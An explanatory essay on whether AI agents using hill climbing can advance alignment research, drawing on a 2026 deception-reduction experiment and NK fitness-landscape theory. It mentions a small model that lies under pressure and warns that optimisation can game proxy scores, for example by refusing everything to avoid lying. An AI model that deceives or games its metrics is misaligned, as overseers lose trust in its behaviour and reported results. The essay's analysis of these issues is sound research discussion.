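# Whether Automated Hill Climbing Can Make Progress in Alignment Research

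## What the question means

Hill climbing is a search method that repeatedly makes a change, measures the result, and keeps the change only if the score goes up. Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as intended and on finding out whether they do. In 2026 researchers began giving alignment problems to AI agents that work by hill climbing, and people in the field disagree about how much alignment research such agents could ever do.

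One of these experiments, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used AI agents to try to reduce deception in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model that will state things it knows to be false when put under pressure. Each agent begins by reading earlier research on the problem and the scores of earlier attempts. It picks a training method, writes a short description of it, and trains the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then runs several deception tests on the retrained model and returns a score. The agent reads the score, changes the method and tries again. Five agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each can see what the others have tried. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme produced the work, counted more than 150 attempts in the deception run. The agents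 chose all the methods themselves, working with a model, tests and rules that people had chosen.

### The basic terms

Alignment research includes both fixing faults in a model's behavior and measuring them. For example, a chatbot might agree with a user who insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a fault researchers call sycophancy. Retraining the chatbot to keep answering "Canberra" is alignment research, and so is writing a test of how often it agrees with users who are wrong.

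A driver with thirty parcels to deliver could use hill climbing to find a short route. The driver writes down any route that visits every address, then swaps two of the stops. If the new route is shorter, the driver keeps it, and otherwise swaps the stops back. The driver then tries another pair. Eventually the route is much shorter, and no single swap can shorten it further. Such a route is called a local optimum. A very different route might be shorter still, but the driver can't reach it by keeping only the swaps that shorten the route.

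An idea landscape is a map of all the possible routes. Two routes lie close together if one swap turns one into the other, and far apart if it takes many. The height of each point is the quality of that route. Hill climbing is a walk uphill, and a local optimum is a summit, which may be lower than others. Sewall Wright introduced this picture into evolutionary biology in 1932, with genotypes in place of routes, and *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) applied it to science. Each point in that paper's model is an approach to a research topic: its questions, instruments, methods and background theories. The height is the significance of what the approach can yield, and scientists learn it only by trying the approach. In the deception experiment, a point would be a complete training recipe, and an agent took half an hour to learn the height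 of each one.

A chemist with a drug that partly works can change one group of atoms, which is local search, or start again from a different class of compound, which is distant search. It is not obvious how a field should divide its people between the two. Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape model suggested that science would do best if everyone explored new approaches. *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (Thoma, 2015) attributes that result to implausible modelling choices and presents another landscape model, which largely supports the common view that a field gains from having followers as well as explorers.

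Hill climbing and local search are the same thing for the driver, but not for an AI agent. Hill climbing is a rule about which attempts to keep, and it doesn't limit how different the next attempt can be. An agent that has read the literature can abandon its method after a bad score and try something unrelated. It can also work out why an attempt failed. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, contrasts this with evolutionary search, in which a program mutates ideas and selects among them by score alone. If one bad setting breaks training, the evolutionary program gets only a low score and may drop the whole direction, whereas an agent can read the training log, fix the setting and rerun the experiment. Ideas that score badly for a long time before they work are harder for hill climbing, because a rule that keeps only gains discards them.

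### Where the question comes from

People planned to hand alignment research to AI before any AI could do it. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, set out three lines of work, the last of which was training AI systems to do alignment research. The three researchers knew of no solution that would keep working however capable AI became, and they thought one would be very hard to find. They chose the more modest goal of building a system that does alignment research faster and better than people, and using it to search for a solution. People would spend more and more of their time reviewing the system's work, because the researchers thought evaluating alignment research was much easier than producing it.

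That document already contains both sides of the later dispute. It says that a useful automated researcher could probably be built without fundamentally new ideas about alignment. It also warns that a paradigm shift in AI might mean that most lessons from current models no longer apply directly, and that the hardest parts of alignment might lie outside the training signal.

Leike called the system an "alignment MVP", after the software industry's term "minimum viable product". Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) argues for aiming at an alignment MVP because it is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. It may also be easier, in which case people might manage to build the MVP but need its help to build the superintelligence.

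OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Leike, that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

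The link between the automated researcher and hill climbing came from what agents could do by 2026, not from either plan. In March 2026, Karpathy (2026) published *autoresearch*, a bare version of the loop. An agent edits a single file of code, trains a small language model for five minutes, checks whether the model has become better at predicting text, keeps or discards the edit, and repeats. It runs about twelve experiments an hour. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that an agent Karpathy left running for two days carried out 700 experiments.

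Some critics told Karpathy that AutoML, an older family of methods for tuning AI models automatically, had done much of this for years. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because the new agent can write any code, learns from its previous experiments and has access to the internet. Kahn also quotes his much broader claim that a swarm of agents can do the same for any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a more efficient proxy.

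Alignment researchers were quick to try automated hill climbing. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues had nine agents work on training a strong AI model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The work on deception and nine other faults followed in August. Wen and colleagues had more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. They wanted to free those researchers from well-specified problems to work on vague and risky ones, where human judgement matters most.

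### The argument to be tested

The case for or against this kind of research rests on three premises.

1. Automated researchers are strongest at iterative search against a score.
2. Such search succeeds when uphill steps lead to high peaks and the score tracks what people want.
3. Alignment problems meet both conditions. (The opposing version: they do not.)

If alignment problems meet both conditions, much of alignment research now mainly requires computing power and well-made tests. Otherwise, agents may keep raising their scores while doing very little to improve safety.

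The premise about what automated researchers do best compares two kinds of task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates crisp tasks, where experts can verify success and agree on the answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether the output is any good. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, while deciding what a research paper implies is a fuzzy one. Wen and colleagues call a research problem "outcome-gradable" if a computer can score the result, and they deliberately chose such a problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls that problem "unusually well-suited to automation" and adds that most alignment problems are much less neat.

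The line between crisp and fuzzy tasks is blurry. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even an agent with the seemingly crisp task of finding prompts that make a model misbehave must decide which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Future agents could also become as good at fuzzy tasks as at crisp ones. If they do, the limits of hill climbing will matter less, because agents will have other ways of doing research.

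The premise about when such search succeeds applies to delivery routes as much as to AI. It has two conditions because the search can fail in two separate ways. First, it can get stuck at the top of a small hill, where every nearby solution scores worse but better ones exist farther away. How often this happens depends on how much the parts of a solution depend on one another, which theorists study with the NK model, a simple method for generating landscapes. Second, the search can find a solution that scores higher than it should because the score is a proxy score, a measurable quantity used in place of the property people want.

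Most of the disagreement is about the premise about alignment. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) lists several areas in which researchers now have a metric to improve. They can measure progress on the weak-teacher problem by the share of the performance gap that the strong model closes. They can test the behaviour of finished models with automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the transcript. They can test control methods, which aim to keep even an untrustworthy AI from doing harm, with automated attacks. In other areas, Leike thinks researchers could probably write a marking scheme, let agents optimise against it, and refine it until it is hard to cheat.

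Bowkis and colleagues are much less hopeful. People trying to make an AI more capable can usually measure what they want to improve, but alignment researchers want to know whether an AI will do harm once deployed, and they cannot safely deploy a powerful AI to find out. They have to study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal, which is a fuzzy task and hard to supervise.

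Both sides can be right about different problems. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a metric improved. In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether an experiment produced anything interesting. In conceptual research, they can do little more than think about it. Carlsmith places a lot of alignment research under normal science and some under conceptual research, so the premise would hold for only part of the field. The rest might still benefit. Carlsmith hopes that automated experiments will improve how people evaluate conceptual work, and Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to the weak-teacher problem would let people train agents for research that no computer can score.

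### Three questions in the word "smooth"

Asking whether alignment is a "smooth" problem combines three questions, and a problem can be smooth in one sense but not in another.

Hill climbing works only if small steps toward the goal produce measurable improvement. With a combination lock, anyone can check whether it is open, and open is exactly what the owner wants. But the lock stays shut whether a guess has three of the four digits right or none, so there is no way to tell which guesses are closer.

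Automated hill climbing needs a way to score success. A philosopher may improve an essay with every draft, but there is no test to run on the drafts, and two good readers may rank them differently, so a machine has no score to climb. Parts of alignment lack such a score today. Anthropic notes that some failures are so rare or so recent that no benchmark for them exists.

The score may not measure the right thing. A teacher who drills a class on past exam papers can raise its marks and still turn out pupils who cannot use the subject. Similarly, a model in the deception experiment could avoid lying by refusing to answer anything. Chen and colleagues therefore threw out any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents to check whether gains extended beyond the tests the agents were optimizing for. Such precautions bring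 the score closer to the aim, but the hidden benchmark is also a proxy. Leike, though optimistic, expects the problem to grow once models do things that people cannot follow, because researchers would then be optimizing for a test that they could not inspect and only partly trusted.

A score can also accurately measure progress on the wrong problem. The essay *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that most safety researchers choose problems because they are easy and neglect the ones on which human survival may depend. Many people in the field would dispute that. But the worry applies with some force to hill climbing, because researchers can only use it on problems where they already have some way to measure progress.

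Almost all of this argument is about scores. Leike lists things that researchers can measure, and Bowkis and colleagues object that these measurements are proxies. Whether small changes to an alignment method tend to lead to much better methods is a separate question that depends on the shape of the landscape.

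## How the NK model makes a landscape rugged

The NK model produces artificial landscapes in which one number, K, sets how strongly the parts of a solution depend on one another. Theorists use artificial landscapes because real ones are too large to map. A solution with only 30 yes-or-no choices has more than a billion versions, and testing them all at half an hour each would take about 60,000 years. On a small artificial landscape, a computer can check every solution, count the local optima and record where hill climbers get stuck.

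### From Wright's picture to a model

Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, pointed out that more than fifty years after Wright introduced the landscape picture, there was still almost no theory of how evolution climbs a landscape with many peaks. They began with the most rugged case possible, in which the quality of every solution is a separate random draw, so a searcher can't use the quality of one solution to predict the quality of its neighbours.

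Kauffman and Levin expected most real landscapes to be less chaotic than that, because a protein with one amino acid changed usually behaves much like the original. Kauffman and colleagues introduced the NK model in 1988 to cover the range between a fully random landscape and a single smooth hill. Later researchers usually cite the version in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes And Its Application to Maturation of the Immune Response* (1989), which Kauffman and Weinberger wrote to explain how the body improves its antibodies during an infection.

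A solution in the model has N components, and each component can be in one of two states, 0 or 1. There are therefore 2^N possible solutions. Two solutions are neighbours if they differ in exactly one component. Building a landscape takes three steps:

1. For each component, pick K other components that affect it.
2. Give each component a table. Its contribution depends on its own state and the states of the K others, which makes 2^(K+1) possible combinations. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each combination.
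3. To find the quality of a solution, look up each component's contribution in its table and take the average of all N contributions.

The quality is W = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N, where each w is one looked-up contribution. K ranges from 0, where no component affects any other, to N−1, where every component affects every other. Kauffman and Weinberger did not know the real effects of these interactions, so they used random numbers. They assumed that real interactions are so complicated that drawing their effects at random would still reproduce the general shape of the landscape.

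Notation varies between papers. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues, 2017) uses L for N and k for K+1, and some other papers use a capital K for K+1.

### Three components by hand

With N=3 there are only eight solutions, so the whole landscape is easy to work out. In the simplest case, K=0, each component has a table with just two entries. Suppose component 1 contributes 0.6 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1, component 2 contributes 0.3 and 0.8, and component 3 contributes 0.5 and 0.2. The solution 000 has a quality of (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.47. Switching component 1 to state 1 adds 0.10, whatever the states of the other two components.

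With K=2, every contribution depends on all three components, so its table has eight entries. The right-hand side of the table below shows an example that Kauffman and Weinberger worked out. Switching component 1 in the solution 000 now changes all three contributions, from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7.

| Solution | Contributions, K=0 | Quality, K=0 | Contributions, K=2 | Quality, K=2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
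| 000 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 001 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 010 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 011 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.83 (peak) |
| 101 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 110 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.73 (peak) | 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 111 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.70 (peak) |

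On the K=0 landscape, a hill climber reaches 110 from any starting point. On the K=2 landscape, the result depends on luck. A climber at 000 can improve by switching either component 1 or component 3. Switching component 1 leads directly to 100, the best solution. Switching component 3 leads to 001, and from there the only way up is through 011 to 111, which has a quality of 0.70. The climber is stuck there because the better peak at 100 is two changes away, and making either change first lowers the quality, to 0.63 or 0.40.

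### Counting the peaks

A landscape with K=0 always has exactly one peak, because each component has one state that is better regardless of the states of the others. Each step switches one component to its better state, and the climber never has to undo it. A random starting solution has about half its components in the wrong state, so the climb takes about N/2 steps.

At the other extreme, K=N−1, changing any component redraws every contribution, so the quality of each solution is unrelated to the quality of its neighbours. A solution is a peak if it is better than all N of its neighbours. Since the qualities of these N+1 solutions are all random draws, the chance that a given solution is a peak is 1/(N+1). There are 2^N solutions, so the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N+1). For N=3 the formula gives 8/4, or two peaks, which happens to match the example above. For N=10 it gives about 93.

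Climbs on a fully random landscape are short because each improvement takes the climber, on average, halfway from its current rank to the top. The number of better neighbours therefore halves on average at every step and soon reaches zero. In Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations with 96 components, climbs averaged about 49 steps when K was 0 and about five when every component affected every other.

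The correlation between the qualities of neighbouring solutions is 1 − (K+1)/N. Changing one component redraws its own contribution and, on average, the contributions of K others. The remaining N−K−1 contributions stay the same, which is why the neighbours' qualities are correlated. With ten components, the correlation is 0.9 when K=0, 0.5 when K=4 and zero when K=9.

Counting peaks is usually hard for values of K between the extremes. It is easy if the components fall into separate blocks, with each component depending on everything in its own block and nothing outside it. Each block is then a small random landscape with K+1 components and an average of 2^(K+1)/(K+2) peaks. A complete solution is a peak only if every block is at one of its own peaks, so multiplying the blocks' expected numbers of peaks gives the expected number for the whole landscape. Hwang and colleagues give a formula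 for this number, which in terms of N and K is 2^N × (1/(K+2))^(N/(K+1)). The table applies it to ten components.

| Arrangement of ten components | K | Correlation between neighbours | Expected peaks | Trials to find the best solution, if the blocks are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent components | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 20 |
| Five pairs | 1 | 0.8 | about 4.2 | 20 |
| Two blocks of five | 4 | 0.5 | about 28 | 64 |
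| One block of ten | 9 | 0 | about 93 | 1,024 |

### Why the arrangement matters

The last column of the table shows how much a searcher gains from knowing which components belong together. With two blocks of five components, the searcher can hold the second block fixed and try all 32 versions of the first. Neither block affects the other, so the best version of the first is the same whatever the second contains. The searcher keeps that version and tries the 32 versions of the second block. These 64 trials are certain to find the best of all 1,024 solutions. With 100 components in twenty blocks of five, 640 trials would be enough to find the best of about 10^30 solutions.

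An ordinary hill climber doesn't use this block structure. It changes one component at a time, and on the same landscape of ten components it will stop at whichever of the 28 or so peaks it reaches first. Engineers call a design modular if it divides into blocks in this way. A modular problem can therefore be very easy for someone who knows where the divisions are, but someone who doesn't know can still get stuck at a peak that isn't the highest.

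Separate blocks produce more peaks than other arrangements with the same N and K. *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (Nowak and Krug, 2015) concluded this after comparing blocks with two other arrangements, one in which each component depends on its neighbours in a ring and one in which it depends on components picked at random. Random dependence gave the fewest peaks, and simulated climbers got highest on those landscapes. These results corrected Kauffman and Weinberger, who had tried the ring and random arrangements and concluded that the choice made little difference. The correlation between neighbouring points on the landscape is the same in all three cases, because it depends only on N and K. Two landscapes can therefore be equally smooth by one measure of ruggedness and differ greatly by another.

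Real problems rarely divide neatly, and a searcher may have to decide which parts to work on first. The simulation study *Dealing with complexity* compared searching a whole system from the start with adding its parts gradually. Adding them gradually could give a clearly better final result, but this advantage could disappear under time pressure. It helped most to start with parts that influenced many others and leave parts that depended on many others until later.

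### When a good change becomes a bad one

Interdependence does not always create extra peaks. Suppose two changes each improve a solution, but making one halves the benefit of the other. The second change is still worth making, so hill climbing will still find it. Extra peaks can appear when making one change means that the other, which would have improved the solution, now makes it worse.

Geneticists call this sign epistasis. Epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on which others are present, and "sign" refers to the effect switching between positive and negative. Without sign epistasis there can be only one peak, because each component has a state that is better in every setting, as in the K=0 landscape, though the size of the benefit may vary. Small values of K therefore often add no peaks. A random landscape with two components has a two-in-three chance of having a single peak.

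The K=2 example above shows how sign epistasis traps a climber. With component 1 held in state 1, switching component 2 from 0 to 1 lowers the quality from 0.83 to 0.63 if component 3 is in state 0, but raises it from 0.40 to 0.70 if component 3 is in state 1. Component 3 depends on component 2 in the same way. Quality is therefore higher when the two components match than when they differ. A climber that has set both to 1 cannot return them to 0 without passing through a lower-quality mismatch.

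Biologists have seen the same thing in yeast. In an evolution experiment described in *Reciprocal sign epistasis between frequently experimentally evolved adaptive mutations causes a rugged fitness landscape*, mutations affecting the gene MTH1 and the genes HXT6/HXT7 each helped the yeast to grow. Each kind arose several times, but yeast with both was at a disadvantage, so a lineage that acquired one never went on to establish the other. Weinreich, Watson and Chao (2005), in *Sign Epistasis and Genetic Constraint on Evolutionary Trajectories*, found many more examples when they reviewed experiments on microbes. They suggested that natural selection may have few routes to the best genotypes.

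### Why peaks get lower as K grows

The large number of peaks in the NK model matters because most of them are not high, at least once K is large. Kauffman and Weinberger ran climbs on 100 landscapes for each combination of N and K and recorded the average quality at which the climbers stopped. The table shows some of their results for 96 components, each depending on the ones next to it. An average solution has a quality of 0.5.

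| K | Average quality at the end of a climb | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 49 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 45 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 28 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 19 |
| 48 | 0.61 | 9 |
| 95 | 0.58 | 5 |

The quality of 0.66 at K=0 is expected, because each component ends up with the better of two random numbers between 0 and 1, which is two thirds on average. A little interdependence helps. With K=2, each component has eight possible contributions instead of two, so some combinations are better than anything available at K=0, and conflicts are still few enough for a climber to find them.

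As K rises further, improving one component affects many others, and a change that is good for half of them is likely to be bad for the rest. In the fully random case, the quality of a solution is an average of 96 unrelated numbers, and nearly all such averages fall close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. A climber stops when it has found the best solution in a group of 97, and the best of 97 draws from such a narrow range isn't much above the average. With more components, the range narrows and the peaks fall closer to the average. Kauffman and Weinberger call this the complexity catastrophe.

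Much better solutions still exist on these landscapes. According to Kauffman and Weinberger, the quality of the best solution does not seem to fall as N grows. However, hill climbing becomes very unlikely to reach it. Size alone does not cause this. With K held at 2, climbers stopped at 0.70 or 0.71 whether there were eight components or 96.

The rule for choosing each step also affects how high a climb gets, though less predictably. Nowak and Krug compared three rules: taking the biggest available improvement, taking any improvement at random, and taking the smallest. When the components formed separate blocks, the biggest-improvement rule climbed highest. When the dependence was random, the smallest-improvement rule did best at some values of K, after climbs so long that many components changed back and forth several times.

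Nobody can measure a real problem's K directly, so Kauffman and Weinberger estimated it for antibodies from the length of the climb. Antibodies typically gain six to eight mutations as they improve, and Kauffman and Weinberger had to set K at about 40 to get climbs of that length in the model. But this is weak evidence for any particular K. Two years earlier, Kauffman and Levin had shown that a completely random landscape would also fit the antibody data fairly well, since it allows at most about ten steps. The model's random interactions may also make climbing harder than real ones do, and biologists have since measured landscapes that have many peaks but are still easy to climb.

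### Long jumps

A climber stuck on a low peak can change many components at once and hope to land somewhere better. Kauffman and Levin call this a long jump. They compare it to moving about in the Alps, where a one-metre step hardly changes a walker's altitude, but the altitude 50 kilometres away is unrelated to the altitude here. Similarly, in the NK model with N=10 and K=4, the correlation between old and new quality falls to 0.5 after one change, 0.22 after two and 0.08 after three. Beyond a certain distance, jumping is the same as picking a new solution at random, even if the landscape is fairly smooth close up.

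Kauffman and Levin worked out how often such jumps succeed. Suppose a searcher starts with a solution of average rank. Half of all solutions are better, so finding one takes about two tries. The new solution will lie, on average, halfway between the old one and the top of the ranking. A quarter of all solutions are better than that, so the next improvement takes about four tries. The one after that takes about eight, and the expected wait keeps doubling. After G tries, the searcher will have made roughly log₂ G improvements, which is about ten after a thousand tries and twenty after a million.

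The derivation treats every improvement as exactly average and slightly overestimates how many there will be. In a series of random draws, the chance that the latest is the best so far is one in two for the second draw, one in three for the third, and so on. Adding up these chances gives six or seven improvements in a thousand tries instead of ten. Kauffman and Levin's tests fell between the two figures or close to the higher one. When they used long jumps to look for short routes through 100 cities, a larger version of the parcel driver's problem, each doubling of the number of tries produced about 0.8 of an improvement. Their results for simulated networks of genes closely matched the original formula. By any of these counts, long jumps soon become a very slow way to improve.

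The route-finding experiment also compared long jumps with smaller changes. When the program swapped two cities at a time, the route improved quickly but nearly stopped improving after about 60 improvements. With two or three swaps at once, it kept improving for longer. The search slowed down again with four swaps, and was slower still with complete rearrangements. According to Kauffman and Levin, a searcher who jumps at random after finding a good hill throws away what it has learned.

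### Why to search far at first and nearby later

A simple case shows why the best distance changes during a search. Suppose there are 100 independent yes-or-no choices, each worth one point if correct. A searcher who guesses at random will start with about 50 points. Changing one answer can gain at most one point. Guessing all 100 again is nearly as likely to improve the score and gains about four points on average when it does, so distant search is clearly better at this stage.

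Suppose the searcher has reached 90 points. Changing one answer still has a one-in-ten chance of gaining a point. Guessing all 100 again has less than one chance in a million billion of beating 90. A good solution is valuable mainly because most of it is already right, and of the two methods, only local search keeps the correct part.

On a rugged landscape there is a third stage, because local search eventually reaches a peak and stops. According to Kauffman and Levin, the searcher must then wait for a long jump to the slope of a higher hill before it can climb locally again. The simulations in *Simulating short- and long-term evolutionary dynamics on rugged landscapes* (2021) show this pattern. Single mutations soon used up the improvements available around a local peak. After a long wait, an inversion, which reverses a stretch of the genome in one step, raised fitness and set off a burst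 of further single mutations.

Kauffman and Levin thought that technology would follow the same course. Soon after the first crude bicycle appeared, it was easy to think of many very different ways to improve it. As designs got better, radical changes rarely paid off, and eventually even small refinements became hard to find. Lobo and Macready (1999), in *Landscapes*, reached a similar conclusion using a model of a firm looking for better production methods. The firm should search far from its current methods while they are poor or average, and closer to them once it has had some success. These are results about models, and researchers have since used patents to test whether real inventors face such landscapes.

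The doubling rule gives a rough standard for judging automated research. If each of the 150 or so attempts in Chen and colleagues' deception run had been an unrelated random draw, the agents would have beaten their previous best only about five times on average. Agents that learn from earlier attempts should do better, either because nearby methods tend to score alike or because they can work out which distant ones are worth trying.

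## When a rugged landscape can still be climbed

A landscape can have thousands of local optima and still be easy to climb if most of its uphill paths lead to high peaks. Biologists call such a landscape navigable. *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps* (Srivastava, Louis and Martin, 2026) defines navigability strictly, as the chance that an uphill path to the highest peak exists from a random starting point. Most experiments use a looser measure, how often a climb made of uphill steps ends on any high peak.

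### Many peaks, easy climbing

Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, studied DHFR, an enzyme that *E. coli* needs to grow and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They varied nine DNA letters in the enzyme's gene, which gives 262,144 variants, and measured bacterial growth in the antibiotic for 99.7% of them. Most variants produced a broken enzyme. The researchers found 514 peaks in a connected region of 135,178 variants, which contained the working ones and their neighbours. At 408 of these peaks, the bacteria grew worse than with the natural gene.

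They then simulated a million climbs from random starting points. Despite all the low peaks, 76.5% of the climbs ended on one of the 74 high ones, where the bacteria were at least a hundred times as resistant to the antibiotic as normal. The low peaks rarely trapped a climber because uphill paths led to the typical low peak from only 28 variants, compared with 69% of the region for the typical high peak. The enzyme works well only with one of two similar amino acids at a particular position, and most successful climbs began by acquiring one of them. Chance largely determined which high peak a climb reached. A thousand climbs from the same variant ended, on average, on about 30 different high peaks.

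In Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to ‘Peak’ Fitness* (2023), the theoretical ecologist James O'Dwyer pointed out that nothing guaranteed this result. On other landscapes, most climbs do end on low peaks. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2024), in *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR*, studied a bacterial protein that switches off genes by attaching to a short stretch of DNA. They varied eight letters of that stretch and measured how strongly TetR suppressed a gene with each version. The landscape of 17,765 versions had 2,092 peaks, and only 58 of them suppressed the gene more strongly than the natural version. About 20% of simulated climbs reached one of those 58, seven times the share expected if climbs ended on peaks at random.

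The count of 2,092 is probably too high, because a version counted as a peak if it beat all its measured neighbours, and on average only a third of a version's neighbours were measured. But when Westmann and colleagues shuffled the measured strengths at random among the same versions, they got about 2,700 peaks, so the real landscape was only somewhat smoother than a random one. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* (Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner, 2026) maps the DNA sites of three more proteins, CRP, Fis and IHF. Between 10% and 15% of climbs reached a high peak, almost three times the rate on the same landscapes after shuffling.

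| Landscape | Variants | Peaks | Share of peaks that are high | Share of climbs ending on a high peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHFR (connected region) | 135,178 | 514 | 14% | 76.5% |
| TetR site | 17,765 | 2,092 | 2.8% | 20% |
| CRP site | 31,975 | 2,154 | 2.8% | 10% |
| Fis site | 43,222 | 2,312 | 7.4% | 15% |
| IHF site | 41,325 | 2,453 | 8.1% | 13% |

Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, doubted that the DHFR result was typical. They simulated climbs on six measured landscapes and counted how many reached the top 14% of peaks. The share ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%, compared with about 25% on a completely random landscape. They also corrected a claim by Papkou and colleagues that the DHFR region has about as many peaks as a random landscape. It has 9% as many when all the variants are shuffled, and 35% as many when only the working ones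 are.

Li and Zhang found that among computer-generated landscapes of the same size, climbs succeeded less often on the more rugged ones. But across the real landscapes, the number of peaks poorly predicted how often climbs succeeded. The hardest of the six to climb, for a fluorescent protein, had 75 peaks among 8,192 variants. The complete DHFR landscape, including the variants with a broken enzyme, had 4,055 peaks among 261,382 variants. Despite this higher density of peaks, 69.1% of climbs reached the top 14%, about twice the share for the fluorescent protein.

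These landscapes all cover a handful of sites in one molecule, and larger ones may behave differently. *The surprising little effectiveness of cooperative algorithms in parallel problem solving* (Reia, Aquino and Fontanari, 2019) compared NK landscapes of different sizes while holding the correlation between neighbours at two thirds. Going from 12 components to 21 raised the average number of peaks from 27 to about 3,075. But the number of solutions grew faster, so the share that were peaks fell from 0.7% to 0.1%, and the search programs did better relative to random guessing on the larger landscapes.

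### Few peaks, hard climbing

Hill climbing can also fail on a landscape with only one peak. Suppose a solution consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and only one of the 1,048,576 combinations works while all the others score zero. Computer scientists call this a needle in a haystack, and a combination lock is an example. A searcher can only guess, and will need about half a million guesses on average even if it never repeats one.

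A plateau is a large region in which every solution has the same score. A climber that accepts only improvements will stay where it started, unless it starts next to a better solution. If it also accepts ties, it can wander across the plateau until it finds a way up. Evolution does this constantly, because many mutations don't affect the molecule that a gene encodes.

Srivastava and colleagues worked out how often such wandering leads to a dead end. They gave each form of a molecule a random quality, so all the sequences that produce the same form have the same quality. A flat region that borders on E other forms then has a 1/(E+1) chance of being a dead end, just as a single solution with E neighbours does on a fully random landscape. For a region that borders on 99 other forms, the chance is 1%. Large flat regions tend to border on more forms than small ones, so they are easier to leave,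 provided that the searcher accepts ties.

A coarse score can stay flat while true quality changes, which creates a false plateau. Suppose a test has 20 questions and a change to a model raises its true success rate from 70% to 72%. The model will answer only 0.4 more questions correctly on average, so its score often won't change, and random variation between runs may make it fall. Papkou and colleagues had a similar difficulty. They could rarely detect differences in growth below 5%, and about 11% of neighbouring variants differed by less than that. When they treated these small differences as ties, their simulated climbs took longer but still reached the high peaks.

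### Peaks depend on the moves and the description

The number of local optima depends on what counts as a single change. The three-component NK landscape with K=2 had two peaks, 111 and a higher one at 100. If a climber can change two components at once, it can go directly from 111 to 100, and 100 is then the only peak.

Larger moves require more trials. With 100 components, there are 100 single changes to test, but 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. At half an hour per trial, testing all the single changes takes about two days, and all the pairs more than three months.

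A rule that gives a searcher more moves to choose from can also put parts of the landscape out of reach. In *Human search in a fitness landscape*, Vuculescu, Pedersen and colleagues (2019) mapped one NK function with eight components under several rules for moving. When every move had to change exactly two components, the landscape split into two halves with no path between them, because such a move never changes whether the number of 1s is even or odd.

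Describing the choices differently has the same effect as changing the moves. Suppose a bicycle's chain and cogs can each be narrow or wide. Wide parts work best, narrow parts work fairly well, and mismatched parts work badly. In the table, the designer first chooses the width of each part separately. In the last column, the designer chooses the width of the chain and whether the cogs match it.

| Chain | Cogs | Quality | Best single change (chain, cogs) | Best single change (chain width, match) |
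|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Narrow | 6 | None (peak) | Widen the chain and keep the match: 8 |
| Narrow | Wide | 2 | Widen the chain: 8 | Make the cogs match: 6 |
| Wide | Narrow | 3 | Widen the cogs: 8 | Make the cogs match: 8 |
| Wide | Wide | 8 | None (peak) | None (peak) |

Both descriptions cover the same four bicycles, with the same qualities. With the first description, a designer who starts with narrow parts is stuck, because widening either part alone lowers the quality from 6 to 3 or 2. With the second, the designer can widen both parts in a single change, and there is only one peak.

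Any landscape can be redescribed so that it has a single peak, by listing all the solutions in order of quality and treating adjacent ones as neighbours. But writing that list requires already knowing how good every solution is. A new description saves work only if a searcher can find it after a few trials, or from knowing how the parts work, as a mechanic knows that a chain has to fit its cogs. A completely random landscape has no pattern that a searcher could use to find such a description.

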